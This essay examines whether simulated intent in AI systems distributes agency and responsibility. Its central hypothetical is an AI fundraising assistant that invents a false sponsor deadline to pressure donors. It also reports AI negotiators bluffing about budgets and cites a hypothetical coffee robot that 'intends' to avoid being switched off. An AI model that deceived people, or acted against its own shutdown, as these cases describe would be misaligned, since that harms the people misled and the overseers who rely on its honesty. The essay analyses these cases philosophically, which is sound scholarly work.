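# Whether simulated goal-directed behaviour in AI can distribute agency to the people and software that act on it

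## The question, an example and the terms

In philosophy, agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to merely causing things to happen. A person who throws a stone through a window acts, while a falling branch that breaks one does not. Software that runs on large language models now produces plans, requests and instructions that read as if their source wanted something, and people and other programs carry them out. "Simulated intent" means output and behaviour organised as if a system had a goal and a plan, whether or not it has either. It is an open question whether agency becomes distributed when somebody acts on simulated intent, meaning that its parts (the aim, the plan, the execution and the accountability) lie with more than one person or thing. Alternatively, the people involved may be the only agents and the software an elaborate tool. The answer affects who is responsible when such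 a plan does harm.

### The pledge case

A charity wants 200 pledges by Friday and gives the job to an AI fundraising assistant. A separate company, the developer, trained the language model that the assistant runs on. The charity is the deployer, the party that sets the model to a purpose, and the staff and volunteers who deal with the assistant are its users. The assistant writes a plan in the first person, listing whom it will contact, in what order and with what message. In the message, the assistant makes up a deadline after which a sponsor will stop matching donations.

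It then asks a volunteer to phone donors and tell them about the deadline, and it sends the same text to a mail program, which posts whatever it receives to the charity's mailing list before anyone has read it. A program that takes the assistant's output as its input, like this mail program, is called a downstream system. One donor gets both the call and the email, and gives money she would otherwise have kept. Either message alone would have been enough to make her give.

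Verbs such as "asks" and "made up" are hard to avoid. They describe how the output looks and are not evidence of what goes on inside the assistant.

The volunteer's state of mind can vary while everything else stays fixed. In one version, she believes the deadline is real. In another, she suspects it is false and phones anyway. In a third, she thinks she is rehearsing with colleagues and reads the script to a real donor without knowing it. Each time, the assistant produces the same text, the mail program does the same thing, and the donor loses the same sum. So if the volunteer carries out the assistant's plan in one version but not another, or deserves blame in one but not another, the difference must come from her state of mind.

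### What kind of thing the assistant is

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. The developer then usually trains it further on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. A model by itself only produces text, and only when prompted. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, contrast this with systems that add memory, planning and tool use to the model. Such a system might learn which films a user likes and, when asked for a cinema ticket, look up the showings, read the reviews and buy the ticket without further prompts. Software companies call these systems agents.

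People still set most of the end goals, as Chai and Railton point out, while the system is free to choose sub-goals and decide how to carry out plans. People use such systems because of that freedom. A driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every turn. In the pledge case, the charity set the target of 200, and the assistant came up with the false deadline as a step towards it. The assistant reaches the donor through the mail program, which is an ordinary tool, and through the volunteer, whose role is closer to that of the wearer in Chai and Railton's example of smart glasses that give instructions for a task. In that example, the software affects the physical world only through a person who does what it suggests.

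### Three questions

The case raises three questions that are easy to confuse. Does the assistant have a goal? Does anything that counts as agency pass to the volunteer and the mail program when they act on its output? Who is responsible for the donor's loss?

Settling whether the assistant has a goal would not settle whether agency has passed to anyone. Even if the assistant really does have the goal of reaching 200 pledges, the phone call might be the volunteer's alone. Human fundraisers certainly have goals, but someone who phones donors at a colleague's suggestion, because she thinks well of the charity, is not thereby exercising her colleague's agency. If the assistant has no goal, the call still follows a script that no human worked out, in service of a target that the charity chose, so there is some case for saying that the aim, plan and execution are divided among the charity, the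 assistant and the volunteer.

Responsibility is a separate question from whether the assistant has a goal or whether agency passes to anyone. If no agency passes, the charity may still have to answer for letting a program send its donors text that nobody had read. If some does pass, the volunteer who believed the deadline was real may be as innocent as the donor. Having a goal would not make the assistant blameworthy either, just as a fox is not blameworthy for having the goal of getting into a henhouse. A court could also order the charity to return the money without deciding whether the assistant wanted it.

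### Agency

In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that brings about a change, such as acid acting on metal. Philosophers usually use the word more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard view explains action in terms of intention and goes back to work by Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. On this view, an event is somebody's action if it is intentional under at least one description. For example, a householder who intentionally turns on a light may alert a burglar without meaning to. Alerting the burglar is still the householder's action, because it is the same event as turning on the light.

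In the pledge case, then, the volunteer who believes in the deadline misleads the donor by intentionally telling her about it, so misleading her is the volunteer's action, though an unintentional one. The same holds in the rehearsal version, since the volunteer intentionally reads a script into a telephone. If programs have no intentions, the mail program's posting is not an action of the program under any description, though it may be somebody else's. Alvin Goldman's variant of the standard view also counts whatever an agent's intentional actions generate as the agent's doing, and an employee of the charity intentionally switched on automatic posting. But the assistant's choice of words came in between, so it is much less obvious than in the burglar's case whether the employee sent a false deadline.

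Davidson's version also requires that the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause the action in the right way. In a well-known example, a nephew is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew wanted the death and caused it, yet he did not kill his uncle intentionally. The charity's position is similar but milder. It wanted the donor's money, and its system got the money in a way that nobody at the charity had in mind. It is hard to say how closely events must match what someone intended when other people and machines carry out the aim.

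Many philosophers think that a view of agency based on intentions is too demanding to cover simple creatures. A bacterium that swims towards food seems to do something, but it is doubtful that it has beliefs. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues offer a notion of "minimal agency", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets beside the standard view. They define an agent as a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that does something by itself in line with a goal or norm. The agent needs no mental picture of the goal. However, they tie the goal to an organism's upkeep of its own metabolism, and they conclude that artificial systems lack even minimal agency.

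Chai and Railton's thin account counts more things as agents. They treat agency as a set of capacities that come in degrees: representing one's surroundings and options, having goals, attaching expected values to possible behaviours, choosing among them, planning over time, learning from unexpected results, and doing all this without outside control. A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when dust builds up has these capacities only to a low degree, but they see little reason not to call it an agent. By this measure the pledge assistant is also an agent, one that does a good deal of planning and whose end goal came from outside.

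Computer scientists tend to start from there. The field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines artificial intelligence as the study of agents that perceive and act, a premise that Wong calls "entirely undefended" in *Interrogating artificial agency*. Wong separates the question of whether a system can act at all from the question of whether a particular piece of its behaviour was an action. Philosophers have mostly worked on the second, Wong observes, because nobody doubted that adult human beings can act. There is real doubt about whether software can. One can try to resolve it by looking at a system's internal organisation or at its behaviour. Wong argues that judging by internal organisation is biased towards architectures like our own, and that people judging by behaviour attribute agency too readily, as they did in a famous experiment with geometric shapes moving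 about a screen. Wong advises using both. The assistant's first-person plan is rather weak behavioural evidence, since a model that has learned from human writing would be likely to phrase a plan that way whatever, if anything, was behind it.

### Intention

If action depends on intention, the meaning of "intention" matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intending to do something later, the intention with which someone acts, and doing something intentionally. A single phone call can involve all three. On Wednesday the volunteer intends to ring a donor the next day. On Thursday she dials with the intention of raising money, and she dials intentionally rather than by accident.

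An intention in the full sense involves an aim, some plan for reaching it, and a commitment to carrying out the plan. Commitment separates intending from wanting. The volunteer may want to go home early and still intend to finish her list. Bratman (1987) built a theory of intention on this point, in which intentions are elements of partial plans that people fill in as they go. Someone who intends to do something tends to stick to it without reconsidering, and reasons from it to the means. Rationality also requires consistency. If the volunteer intends to finish the list and believes that she cannot do so without staying late, she must either intend to stay late or give up her intention to finish.

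By this standard, the assistant's text contains an aim and a plan, but so does a chapter of a novel in which the characters plan a robbery. It would be better evidence of commitment if, over time, the assistant kept to its target when the first replies were poor, worked out the missing steps, and dropped options that clashed with steps already taken. A system with memory and tools can outwardly do all of that. This leaves open whether the aim is the system's own, borrowed from the people who built and use it, or only a manner of speaking.

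Intending something also differs from foreseeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Anscombe's case of a man whose job is to pump water into a house. He learns that the water is poisoned and goes on pumping. He does not want to hurt anyone, but he does poison the household intentionally. The volunteer who suspects that the deadline is false is in a somewhat similar position. She has less evidence than he does, and the stronger her suspicion, the closer her case is to his. The volunteer who thinks she is rehearsing does not foresee a gift.

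### Moral agency and responsibility

A moral agent is one whom others can properly hold responsible for what it does. If bacteria count as agents, most agents are not moral agents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* takes the normal human adult as the model case and describes two main accounts of what makes an adult a moral agent. One, in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, is based on the ability to deliberate and act on reasons. The other, in the tradition of David Hume, is based on feelings such as sympathy, shame and resentment, through which people respond to one another's conduct. On either account, the gradual change from infant to adult suggests that moral agency is a matter of degree. The assistant can produce sentences that cite reasons or express regret. A Kantian would have to ask whether reasons guide what it does, and a Humean whether it feels anything.

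The word "responsible" covers several relations. Saying that a faulty gasket was responsible for a breakdown means only that the gasket caused it. Causal responsibility requires no mind, so the assistant and the mail program can bear it as well as the volunteer. It is hard to assign here, though, because the donor received the message twice. A common test for a cause is to ask what would have happened without it. The donor would have given after either the call or the email alone, so by that test neither message made a difference. There would have been no gift without the text that the assistant wrote, so the test counts that text as a cause but not the two parties that delivered it to the donor.

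Blameworthiness requires more than causing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She caused it, but it is doubtful that she is to blame. The volunteer who believes in the deadline resembles her, if nothing about the script should have made her check. The volunteer who has suspicions loses at least part of that excuse. The volunteer who thinks she is rehearsing has the best excuse for misleading the donor, though she might deserve blame for an earlier failure, such as not reading her briefing.

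Being answerable means owing other people an account of what happened and having to respond to their complaints. This often follows from a role rather than from any fault. A doctor is responsible for prescribing the right drug before anything has gone wrong, and the director of the charity is likewise responsible for what it sends to donors. If the donor complains, the director owes her an explanation even if every member of staff behaved reasonably. The volunteer can explain her own part. The mail program has no reasons to give. The assistant can generate text that reads like an explanation, but the text may not describe what produced the message.

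Legal liability, finally, is a consequence that the law attaches to the event, such as a duty to pay compensation, a fine or a criminal penalty. It can fall on a party that did nothing blameworthy, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's mistake. The charity could therefore be liable for the donor's loss even if nobody is to blame for it. Philosophers call this absence of anyone to blame a responsibility gap.

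## Whether simulated intent is a kind of intent

### Original, derived and as-if aims

The pledge assistant works towards 200 pledges. Whether that target is its own aim, a borrowed one or only a manner of speaking is a question about intentionality, philosophers' term for being about something or aimed at something. Beliefs, wishes and intentions have it, and so do maps and sentences. John Searle distinguished three cases. A thirsty woman's wish for water has intrinsic intentionality, because it is aimed at water without anyone having given it that aim. Others call this "original" intentionality, using John Haugeland's word. If she writes "I am thirsty", the sentence has derived intentionality, because the marks mean something only through the people who write and read them. In the third case, as-if intentionality, people describe something as having an aim when it has none, as when they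 say that a river seeks the sea.

This rests on a more general contrast between intrinsic features, which exist independently of observers, and observer-relative features, which exist only in relation to them. *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions* gives the mass of an electron as an example of an intrinsic feature. Being a screwdriver is observer-relative, since a piece of steel counts as one only because people make and use it to drive screws.

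On Searle's view, the assistant's text has derived intentionality. The words "200 pledges by Friday" are about pledges because English speakers use them that way, and the charity set the target. Saying that the assistant wants the pledges would be as-if talk. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, takes this view of AI systems in general. People set a system's "intentions" from outside, and when it fails to serve its purpose, its manufacturers and operators modify it, as they would any other tool.

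The false deadline is harder to classify. A map means what it does because a mapmaker or a reader meant something by it, but nobody at the charity or the developer meant to announce a deadline. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, suggest how the deadline's intentionality could still be derived. On their account, a language model takes on the intentionality of the texts it was trained on, which they call second-order derived intentionality. When the model writes out a chain of reasoning and continues from it, its own derivative output shapes what it writes next, which adds a third order. Human fundraisers have written many appeals with deadlines, and the assistant's deadline would derive from those.

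In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay cite a finding that complicates the idea that everything in a model is borrowed. A neural network training on arithmetic problems may spend thousands of steps memorising answers, then fairly suddenly begin to solve problems it was not trained on, because it has learned a general procedure that nobody programmed. Searle could accept this and still deny that the network means anything by what it does, just as a river means nothing by carving a bed that nobody designed.

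### Dennett's reply

Daniel Dennett rejected the idea of original intentionality. Working out a chess program's next move from its circuits would take far too long, so people can instead assume that the program is trying to win and ask what a good player would do in its position. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. In his view, a system has a goal if assuming that goal reliably predicts its behaviour, and there is no deeper fact about whether it really has the goal.

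Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* proposes a minimal notion of a goal. A system has a goal if attributing the goal helps to predict, understand or control what the system does, and if the system aims for some state in many kinds of situation and tends to maintain it when disturbed. A chess program meets these conditions, but a pocket calculator does not, because it has no state that it continually seeks out. Dung adds that these patterns of behaviour are objective, so whether a system has a goal does not depend on who is observing it.

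This gives Dennett's followers a way to deal with the river. Anyone who knows that water runs downhill gains nothing by adding that it wants to reach the sea, and would make worse predictions, since a river that runs into a basin without an outlet stays there. By contrast, someone who treats the assistant as trying to get 200 pledges will expect a new message or a longer list of names if the first donors refuse. Nobody could practically make that prediction by following the arithmetic inside the model.

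Dennett argued that even human aims are derived, because natural selection, which has no aims itself, produced human brains much as engineers produce devices. If he is right, the assistant does not differ from the volunteer just because the charity gave it its target. Searle objected that nothing would then have literal, intrinsic mental states, yet a person's thirst seems to be one. Dennett accepted that nothing has such states, and the two never settled the matter.

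A more practical difficulty is that the same behaviour often fits several goals. The assistant might be aiming at pledges, at text that resembles a good fundraising plan, or at whatever the people who rated its answers in training would have liked. Dung thinks that the goal of accurate text prediction best predicts how a large language model behaves before further training. Any of these goals could lead to the false deadline. Telling them apart requires a situation in which they lead to different behaviour.

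### Storms and calculations

In his 1980 paper on minds and programs, Searle observed that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched, and asked why anyone should expect a simulation of understanding to understand. The same question applies to goals. His critics pointed out that simulating some processes means carrying them out. For example, a program that imitates a pocket calculator and shows 12 when someone enters 7 + 5 has added 7 and 5.

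Whether a simulated goal is a goal depends on what makes something a goal. A simulated storm is not a storm because it has no wind or water, but simulating a calculation produces a real one, since almost any material can get from the right inputs to the right outputs by suitable steps. If a goal is a pattern in behaviour, as Dennett thought, the simulation has one. If it is a state that only certain physical systems can produce, as Searle thought of the mental states of living brains, a program that reproduces the pattern may still lack it.

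Searle also had an answer to the calculator example, because he came to argue that calculation is itself observer-relative. The shape on the display stands for twelve because people read it that way, so it has no intrinsic meaning that a copy could lose. On this account, the example shows only that derived things can be copied. The example will not persuade anyone who thinks that wanting something is unlike displaying a number.

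An intention involves an aim, a plan and a commitment, and a simulation may reproduce some of these without the others. A simulated plan is still a plan, because the assistant's list of donors and messages can guide the volunteer whoever or whatever wrote it. Commitment in Bratman's sense is largely a matter of what one goes on to do, so a program that reliably keeps to its plan has at least the outward part of commitment. Whether a simulated aim is a real aim remains disputed. If having an aim requires that success matters to the one who has it, a program could have a plan and keep to it without having an aim.

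The donor's loss is real whether or not the goal behind it is. If somebody wired a simulated storm to a garden sprinkler, people on the lawn would get wet without there being a storm. Much like the sprinkler, the mail program gives the assistant's output effects in the world without changing what the output is.

### Playing a character

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed that a chatbot is best thought of as playing a part. The model is trained on text from a great many speakers and can continue the words of almost any of them. Further training and an opening text hidden from the user cast it as a helpful assistant. On this view, when the chatbot writes "I want to help", the desire belongs to the character, as Macbeth's ambition belongs to Macbeth and not to the actor.

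A guessing game illustrates the idea. A person who agrees to think of an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it normally picks one and sticks to it, but a chatbot may not have picked anything. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. On this view, the model likewise maintains a range of characters consistent with the conversation so far, rather than a single one, and the range narrows as the text grows.

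On this view, the model in the pledge case has written the part of a keen and unscrupulous fundraiser. That explains well why the plan is in the first person, but it is less clear that it shows there is no goal. An actor who plays a poisoner also has intentions of his own, such as keeping to the script, and the poisoner's aims are pretended because they contrast with these. If a language model has no such second set of aims, someone who follows Dennett can say that the character's goal is the only one to attribute, and that it belongs to whatever system produces the behaviour.

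An actor also doesn't carry out the act. The wine on stage contains no poison, but the assistant's message goes to real donors. Shanahan and his colleagues accepted that a system playing a dangerous role could do as much harm as a person who intended it.

The guessing game is still a reason not to attribute a goal too readily. If the assistant would have served a quite different end had someone regenerated its answer, the first answer is not evidence of a settled aim. Someone who follows Dennett should agree, since an aim that changes from one run to the next can't be used to predict behaviour. The disagreement is then partly about how stable a system's goals are, which is an empirical question. Researchers can now examine longer stretches of behaviour in the agents that developers have built on language models since 2023.

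### A test for the reason behind an act

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that makes this kind of question testable. The definition concerns the intention with which an agent acts, as when the volunteer dials to raise money. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent, had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends their growth.

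The definition separates aims from side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would not start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were certain to burn anyway. So he intends to get the money but does not intend to destroy the car. By the same reasoning, the man who goes on pumping poisoned water does not intend to poison the household. This is compatible with the view that he poisons it intentionally, because Ward and colleagues treat intentional action as a separate notion.

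Suppose that asking the volunteer to phone lowers the assistant's score by 1 and that the pledges from her calls raise it by 10. Asking then yields 9 and silence yields 0. The calls also increase the volunteer's phone bill, which doesn't affect the score. This example leaves out the mail program for now. To apply the test, we hold an outcome fixed at the value it would have if the assistant asked, then check whether silence would score at least as well.

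| Outcome held fixed | Value of asking | Value of silence | Is the outcome a reason for asking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 | – |
| The pledges | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| The phone bill | 9 | 0 | No |
| The pledges and the phone bill | 9 | 10 | Only the pledges are |
| The donors' belief in the deadline | 9 | 10 | Yes |

The formal definition requires the expected value of what the agent actually does to be no greater than that of an alternative with the outcome fixed. For the pledges, 9 ≤ 10 holds, so they were a reason for asking. For the phone bill, the condition would be 9 ≤ 0, which fails. Fixing both outcomes together satisfies the inequality, but the definition also requires the set of outcomes to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set would satisfy it. This excludes the phone bill, because the pledges alone are sufficient.

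The table's last line matters more for the pledge case. If donors were going to believe in the deadline anyway, and give because of it, the assistant could stay silent and still collect 10. Their false belief therefore also counts as intended, as a means to the pledges. Ward and colleagues designed the definition to work this way. In one of their examples, a robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans, run the machine and avoid being switched off before the coffee is ready.

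The minimal set can contain more than one outcome. Someone might give to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, when none of these reasons would have been enough alone. They intend all three outcomes, but not the newsletter that comes with the donation. Under the definition, an agent can also intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others. A video service that shows addictive content intends its user to watch, except when the user has fallen asleep with the app running, because the video would then have played regardless of what the service chose.

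That exception bears on the donor who received both the call and the email. If the email was going out whatever the assistant decided about the volunteer, and the email alone would have brought in the gift, asking the volunteer could not affect this donor's gift. An agent whose model included those facts would not have intended to cause the gift by asking. An agent whose model left out the fact that both messages would reach the same person could have intended it, because intent depends on the agent's own model of causes and effects. Ward and colleagues reason the same way about the nephew who accidentally runs over his uncle. He does not know that the pedestrian is his uncle, so he does not intend to kill the pedestrian.

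Such a model is hard to extract from a neural network, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition. An observer makes an outcome certain in advance and checks whether the system then behaves differently. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for a system that makes the best choice after every such change and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Under the behavioural version, even a thermostat may count as intending to warm a room, because it leaves the heating off if the room will be warm anyway. They acknowledge that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate for systems that better fit the model of a rational agent.

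It can nonetheless distinguish goals that produce the same behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs through a level to collect a coin. Researchers trained one program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the character, the program ignored it and kept running right. Ward and colleagues interpret this as showing that getting the coin was not, at least by itself, the reason for its behaviour. A program trained with coins in varied places would also have appeared to pursue the coin on the original levels, but it changed course to collect coins in other places, so getting the coin was intended.

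Ward and colleagues then tried the method on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They gave it the goal of making the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the question already mentioned a banana, it gave no hints and agreed that a banana was a good choice. When the question mentioned an apple, it still hinted. In another version, they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and it first steered the conversation towards monkeys. In these exchanges, its behaviour depended on whether the goal had been reached and whether an intermediate step was needed.

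In another, less clear-cut demonstration, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives, since it stopped once the user had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues give two possible explanations for the refusal. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone to make it. Or it may have recognised them from the start, and the extra sentence made avoiding harm outweigh being helpful. In that case, the teaching may have been intentional.

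The same problem would arise with the assistant. One could tell it that all 200 pledges had come in and see whether it still asked the volunteer to phone. If it stopped, it might have been asking in order to get the pledges, or the news might have made a thank-you note the more likely continuation. Varying the wording and adding irrelevant news would help show which explanation is right. Ward and colleagues' demonstrations with GPT-4 consist of a handful of conversations, and the researchers had to judge for themselves when an answer had changed in meaning.

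### Persistence and bluffing

Gervais and Nay studied systems that work for longer without help. In their first experiment, an AI agent had to build a web service that other programs could query after logging in. As it worked, the environment produced one failure after another: missing software components, denied file permissions, a network port already in use, and a corrupted configuration file. They ran fifty trials, randomising the order and severity of the failures.

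The agent did not change its objective in any of the fifty runs. It sometimes gave up, but when it did, it named the obstacle and did not present an easier task as the assigned one. It rarely just repeated a failed command and more often changed its approach, sometimes by switching programming languages. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of failure were active at once, apparently because small fixes could not work and it had to start over. Some of the runs counted as giving up still ended with complete code that the environment would not allow to run.

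Dung's minimal notion of a goal requires this kind of steadiness, and the result is some evidence that a model's aims are not always as loose as its choice of object in the guessing game. The evidence is weaker than the zero suggests. With no cases in fifty trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. The design also put obstacles in the agent's way but offered it no tempting alternative. The objective that persisted came from the instructions, and one would expect the same persistence from a system playing the part of a diligent programmer.

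In the second experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software licence in a hundred sessions. One had instructions to keep the cost low, keep the terms flexible and get access to the source code. The other had instructions to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a contract template or advice on tactics. Every session ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the permitted rounds, and the contracts included terms that neither agent's instructions mentioned. The agents also bluffed, opening with extreme offers and claiming budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

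An invented budget ceiling is much like an invented deadline, so the result makes the pledge case more realistic. Rehak argues, however, that AI systems cannot lie, because lying requires knowing the truth and deliberately departing from it, and these systems have no such knowledge or motive. Gervais and Nay use the term "strategic misrepresentation", which is easier to defend if it means only that the false claims helped the agent that made them. Human negotiators often bluff about budgets and write about doing so, which means a model could produce the bluff because it is common in such conversations. Ward and colleagues' test could provide evidence that the desired price was the reason for the bluffing, if the bluffing stopped once the other side had accepted that price but continued after concessions that did not matter.

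Gervais and Nay say that the experiments took place in controlled settings, covered selected aspects of autonomy and do not represent all AI systems. They do not take the results as evidence of consciousness or moral agency, but they hold that a court can treat conduct as intentional for a particular purpose without finding that a mind produced it. In describing the experiments, they name no model, give no completion percentages and include no comparison group, so their account does not show whether a human programmer, or an older and simpler program, would have performed differently.

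Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, designed and ran the experiments and carried out the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. Gervais and Nay present this as another illustration of how much such systems can do from a short human instruction. It is also a reason for caution, because categories such as "gave up" and "changed objective" require judgement, and an AI system made the first judgements about the behaviour of other AI systems. An independent repetition with human raters would provide much stronger evidence.

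### Whether an aim needs a self to belong to

Barandiaran and Almendros hold that whether behaviour is an action depends on how the system behind it is organised, and that performance cannot make up for the wrong organisation. A longer run of trials would therefore not change their view. They divide minimal agency, a notion developed by Barandiaran and others, into three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient.

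Individuality means the system produces or at least sustains itself, and thereby separates itself from its surroundings. A bacterium does this by making its own components and the membrane around them. Normativity means the system's own activity makes some things good or bad for it. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it keeps that activity going, and a poison that dissolves the membrane is bad. Interactional asymmetry means the system is the source of its interactions with its surroundings, as the bacterium is when it swims towards sugar. When a nurse turns a patient over in bed, the patient benefits from the movement but does not perform it.

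Barandiaran and Almendros do not require a metabolism, since they think a person's habits can also form a self-sustaining network. Someone who sees herself as a philosopher writes philosophy, and writing it helps her remain a philosopher. Her standards of success come from the way of life her actions maintain. In much the same way, a volunteer who sees herself as a supporter of the charity could have her own reasons for making calls.

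They argue that a language model fails the individuality condition because people build, run and maintain it, and its own operation does nothing to keep it in existence. It is also unclear what the individual would be. Possible candidates are the text that passes through the model, the mathematical operations that transform the text, and the hardware, which works the same way whatever the text is about.

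The model fails on normativity because the measure of error used in its training came from outside it, and a wrong answer poses no threat to it. Barandiaran and Almendros describe its output as purpose-structured, because it learned from text that people wrote for a purpose, and purpose-bounded, because further training keeps the output within limits that people find sensible. They deny that the model is purposeful, because that would require it to care about the goal throughout the activity. As a sign of this, they say that models often recognise their mistakes when asked but never notice them unprompted.

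Barandiaran and Almendros give a more qualified verdict on interactional asymmetry. A model on its own only responds to prompts. It resembles the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and depends on notes and photographs to know what he is doing. But a model's output becomes part of its next input, and with memory, planning and tools it can in effect write its own notes. They accept that this makes the machine somewhat more the source of the activity. They also think a person and a model can form an intention together as the person acts, which they call midtended agency.

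The claim about mistakes now looks too strong. In Gervais and Nay's first experiment, the agent changed its approach after failures without being told to. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that an error message works as a prompt, and that correcting a failure is different from minding it. But then how a system responds to failure could no longer count in favour of their view, which would depend on the claim that goals must arise from a system's own upkeep.

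Functionalists reject that claim. They define mental states by what they do: how they respond to input, combine with one another and lead to output. Barandiaran and Almendros state the view fairly before arguing against it. Someone reads that it will rain, knows that umbrellas keep people dry and takes one. On this view, the person is reasoning because of how they get from the information to the conclusion, and a language model can get there the same way. It can't pick up the umbrella, but it could tell a person to take it or signal a car to close its windows. In the pledge case, a functionalist would look at how the target, the information about donors and the choice of message are connected, not at what the assistant is made of.

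Dung also argues that a theory of agency should allow in principle for agents with different origins and materials, because otherwise it could not describe how artificial systems differ from one another. Dung thinks it would also be implausible to deny agency to a machine identical to a human being in behaviour and functional organisation. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that nothing is functionally identical to an organism unless it also has to maintain itself. If so, Dung's example is circular. The disagreement depends on whether a system must be at risk of disintegrating in order to fail by its own standards.

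An account of agency can exclude present language models without requiring life or consciousness. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) require only that a system's actions and goals always depend on its own history, its repertoire of possible behaviour and its environment, and that they change these in turn. A cat that has learned to enjoy pushing mugs off tables meets this requirement. They conclude that language models do not yet meet it, but that adding memory and tools might enable them to. On such an account, it would matter whether the pledge assistant remembers which appeals worked last month and changes its goals as a result.

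### Agency by degrees

Like Chai and Railton, Dung treats agency as a matter of degree, but divides it into five separate dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. A system can score high on some and low on others. To be an agent at all, it needs only minimal goal-directedness, because without that the other abilities would have nothing to serve.

Above the minimum, a system is more goal-directed if it chooses actions by representing how good various outcomes are and which actions lead to them than if it has merely learned which actions tend to work. A system has some autonomy if it starts acting without being prompted, and it has more if it learns more for itself. ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy as Dung describes it, because it waits for a prompt. The pledge assistant needs someone to start the campaign but takes many steps after that, so it would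 score somewhat higher.

Efficacy depends on whether the system can affect the world without a person in between. A language model that only produces text for someone to act on has no efficacy. The assistant has none when it works through the volunteer, who can decline to phone, and at least some when it works through the mail program, which sends whatever it receives. The difference would remain even if the volunteer followed the script word for word. The plan and the message are the same in both cases, so efficacy depends on the arrangement as much as on the model.

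Planning means making decisions that depend on one another over time, and having learned that some things are worth getting because they lead to others. Inventing a deadline to get pledges looks like planning, although a model could also reproduce the trick from its training text without working out what it is good for. Dung uses "intentionality" to mean acting for reasons. A system has it if its beliefs combine flexibly and respond to evidence, and if it can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. Dung leaves open whether a system could act for reasons in some less demanding way. Consciousness is not part of the definition of any dimension, though some kinds of agency may require it.

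This lets one describe the assistant fairly precisely as clearly goal-directed in the minimal sense, moderately autonomous, effective through one channel but not the other, and apparently able to plan, though it is doubtful whether it acts for reasons. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil object that this leaves out whether a system is an agent or merely has some of an agent's qualities. They argue that people need to know this because they treat the two differently, relying on a machine but trusting a person. Dung does supply a threshold, minimal goal-directedness, but it is so low that bacteria meet it, and it would not help the charity decide whether to let the assistant write to donors unsupervised. The scores for efficacy and planning would be more useful for that.

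### What "functionally simulates intent" commits one to

Saying that the assistant functionally simulates an intention to raise 200 pledges is a claim about how its behaviour fits together, and that claim could be false. For it to be true, the assistant would need to have a first-person plan, show the outward signs of commitment, and stop asking once the pledges were in. If the assistant kept announcing the deadline after the 200th pledge, either the claim would be wrong or the goal would be something else, such as raising as much money as possible.

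The claim should also specify the period and conditions it covers. Evidence that a system keeps to its instructions through an afternoon of technical failures does not show that it would do so for a month, or that it would still have any aim if the instructions were removed. The experiments come closest to supporting the modest claim that the system pursues the target for as long as the target is in its instructions.

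The claim does not require the assistant to be conscious, to have original intentionality or to be lying when it gives a false deadline. Nor does it require that the assistant lack real intent, though the word "simulates" may suggest this. Searle could agree that the assistant behaves as described but hold that it wants nothing, while Dennett could hold that there is nothing more to wanting than behaving this way. Both would make the same predictions about what the assistant will do if the first ten donors refuse.

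The claim also leaves open whose action the phone call is. That depends on how the volunteer comes to follow the assistant's plan.

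## What it could mean for agency to be distributed

### What could pass from one party to another

If the assistant distributes agency to the volunteer, something must pass from one to the other. It might be an aim. If the volunteer starts to care about reaching 200 pledges because the assistant mentioned the figure, she has adopted the charity's target. It might be a plan, such as the order of the calls and the story about the sponsor. It might be an ability, since a good script lets her persuade donors she could not have persuaded before. It might also be authority to speak for the charity, or a share of the responsibility for what donors lose.

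An aim or a plan can be passed on without being lost. The assistant's output is still organised around the target of 200 pledges after the volunteer adopts it. Authority has to come from someone who holds it. The charity can allow the volunteer to speak for it, and the assistant can relay that permission, but the assistant has no authority of its own to give. Some ability passes from the volunteer to the assistant, because her phone call gives its plan a reach that generated text lacks. Whether more responsibility for one party means less for another is a separate moral question.

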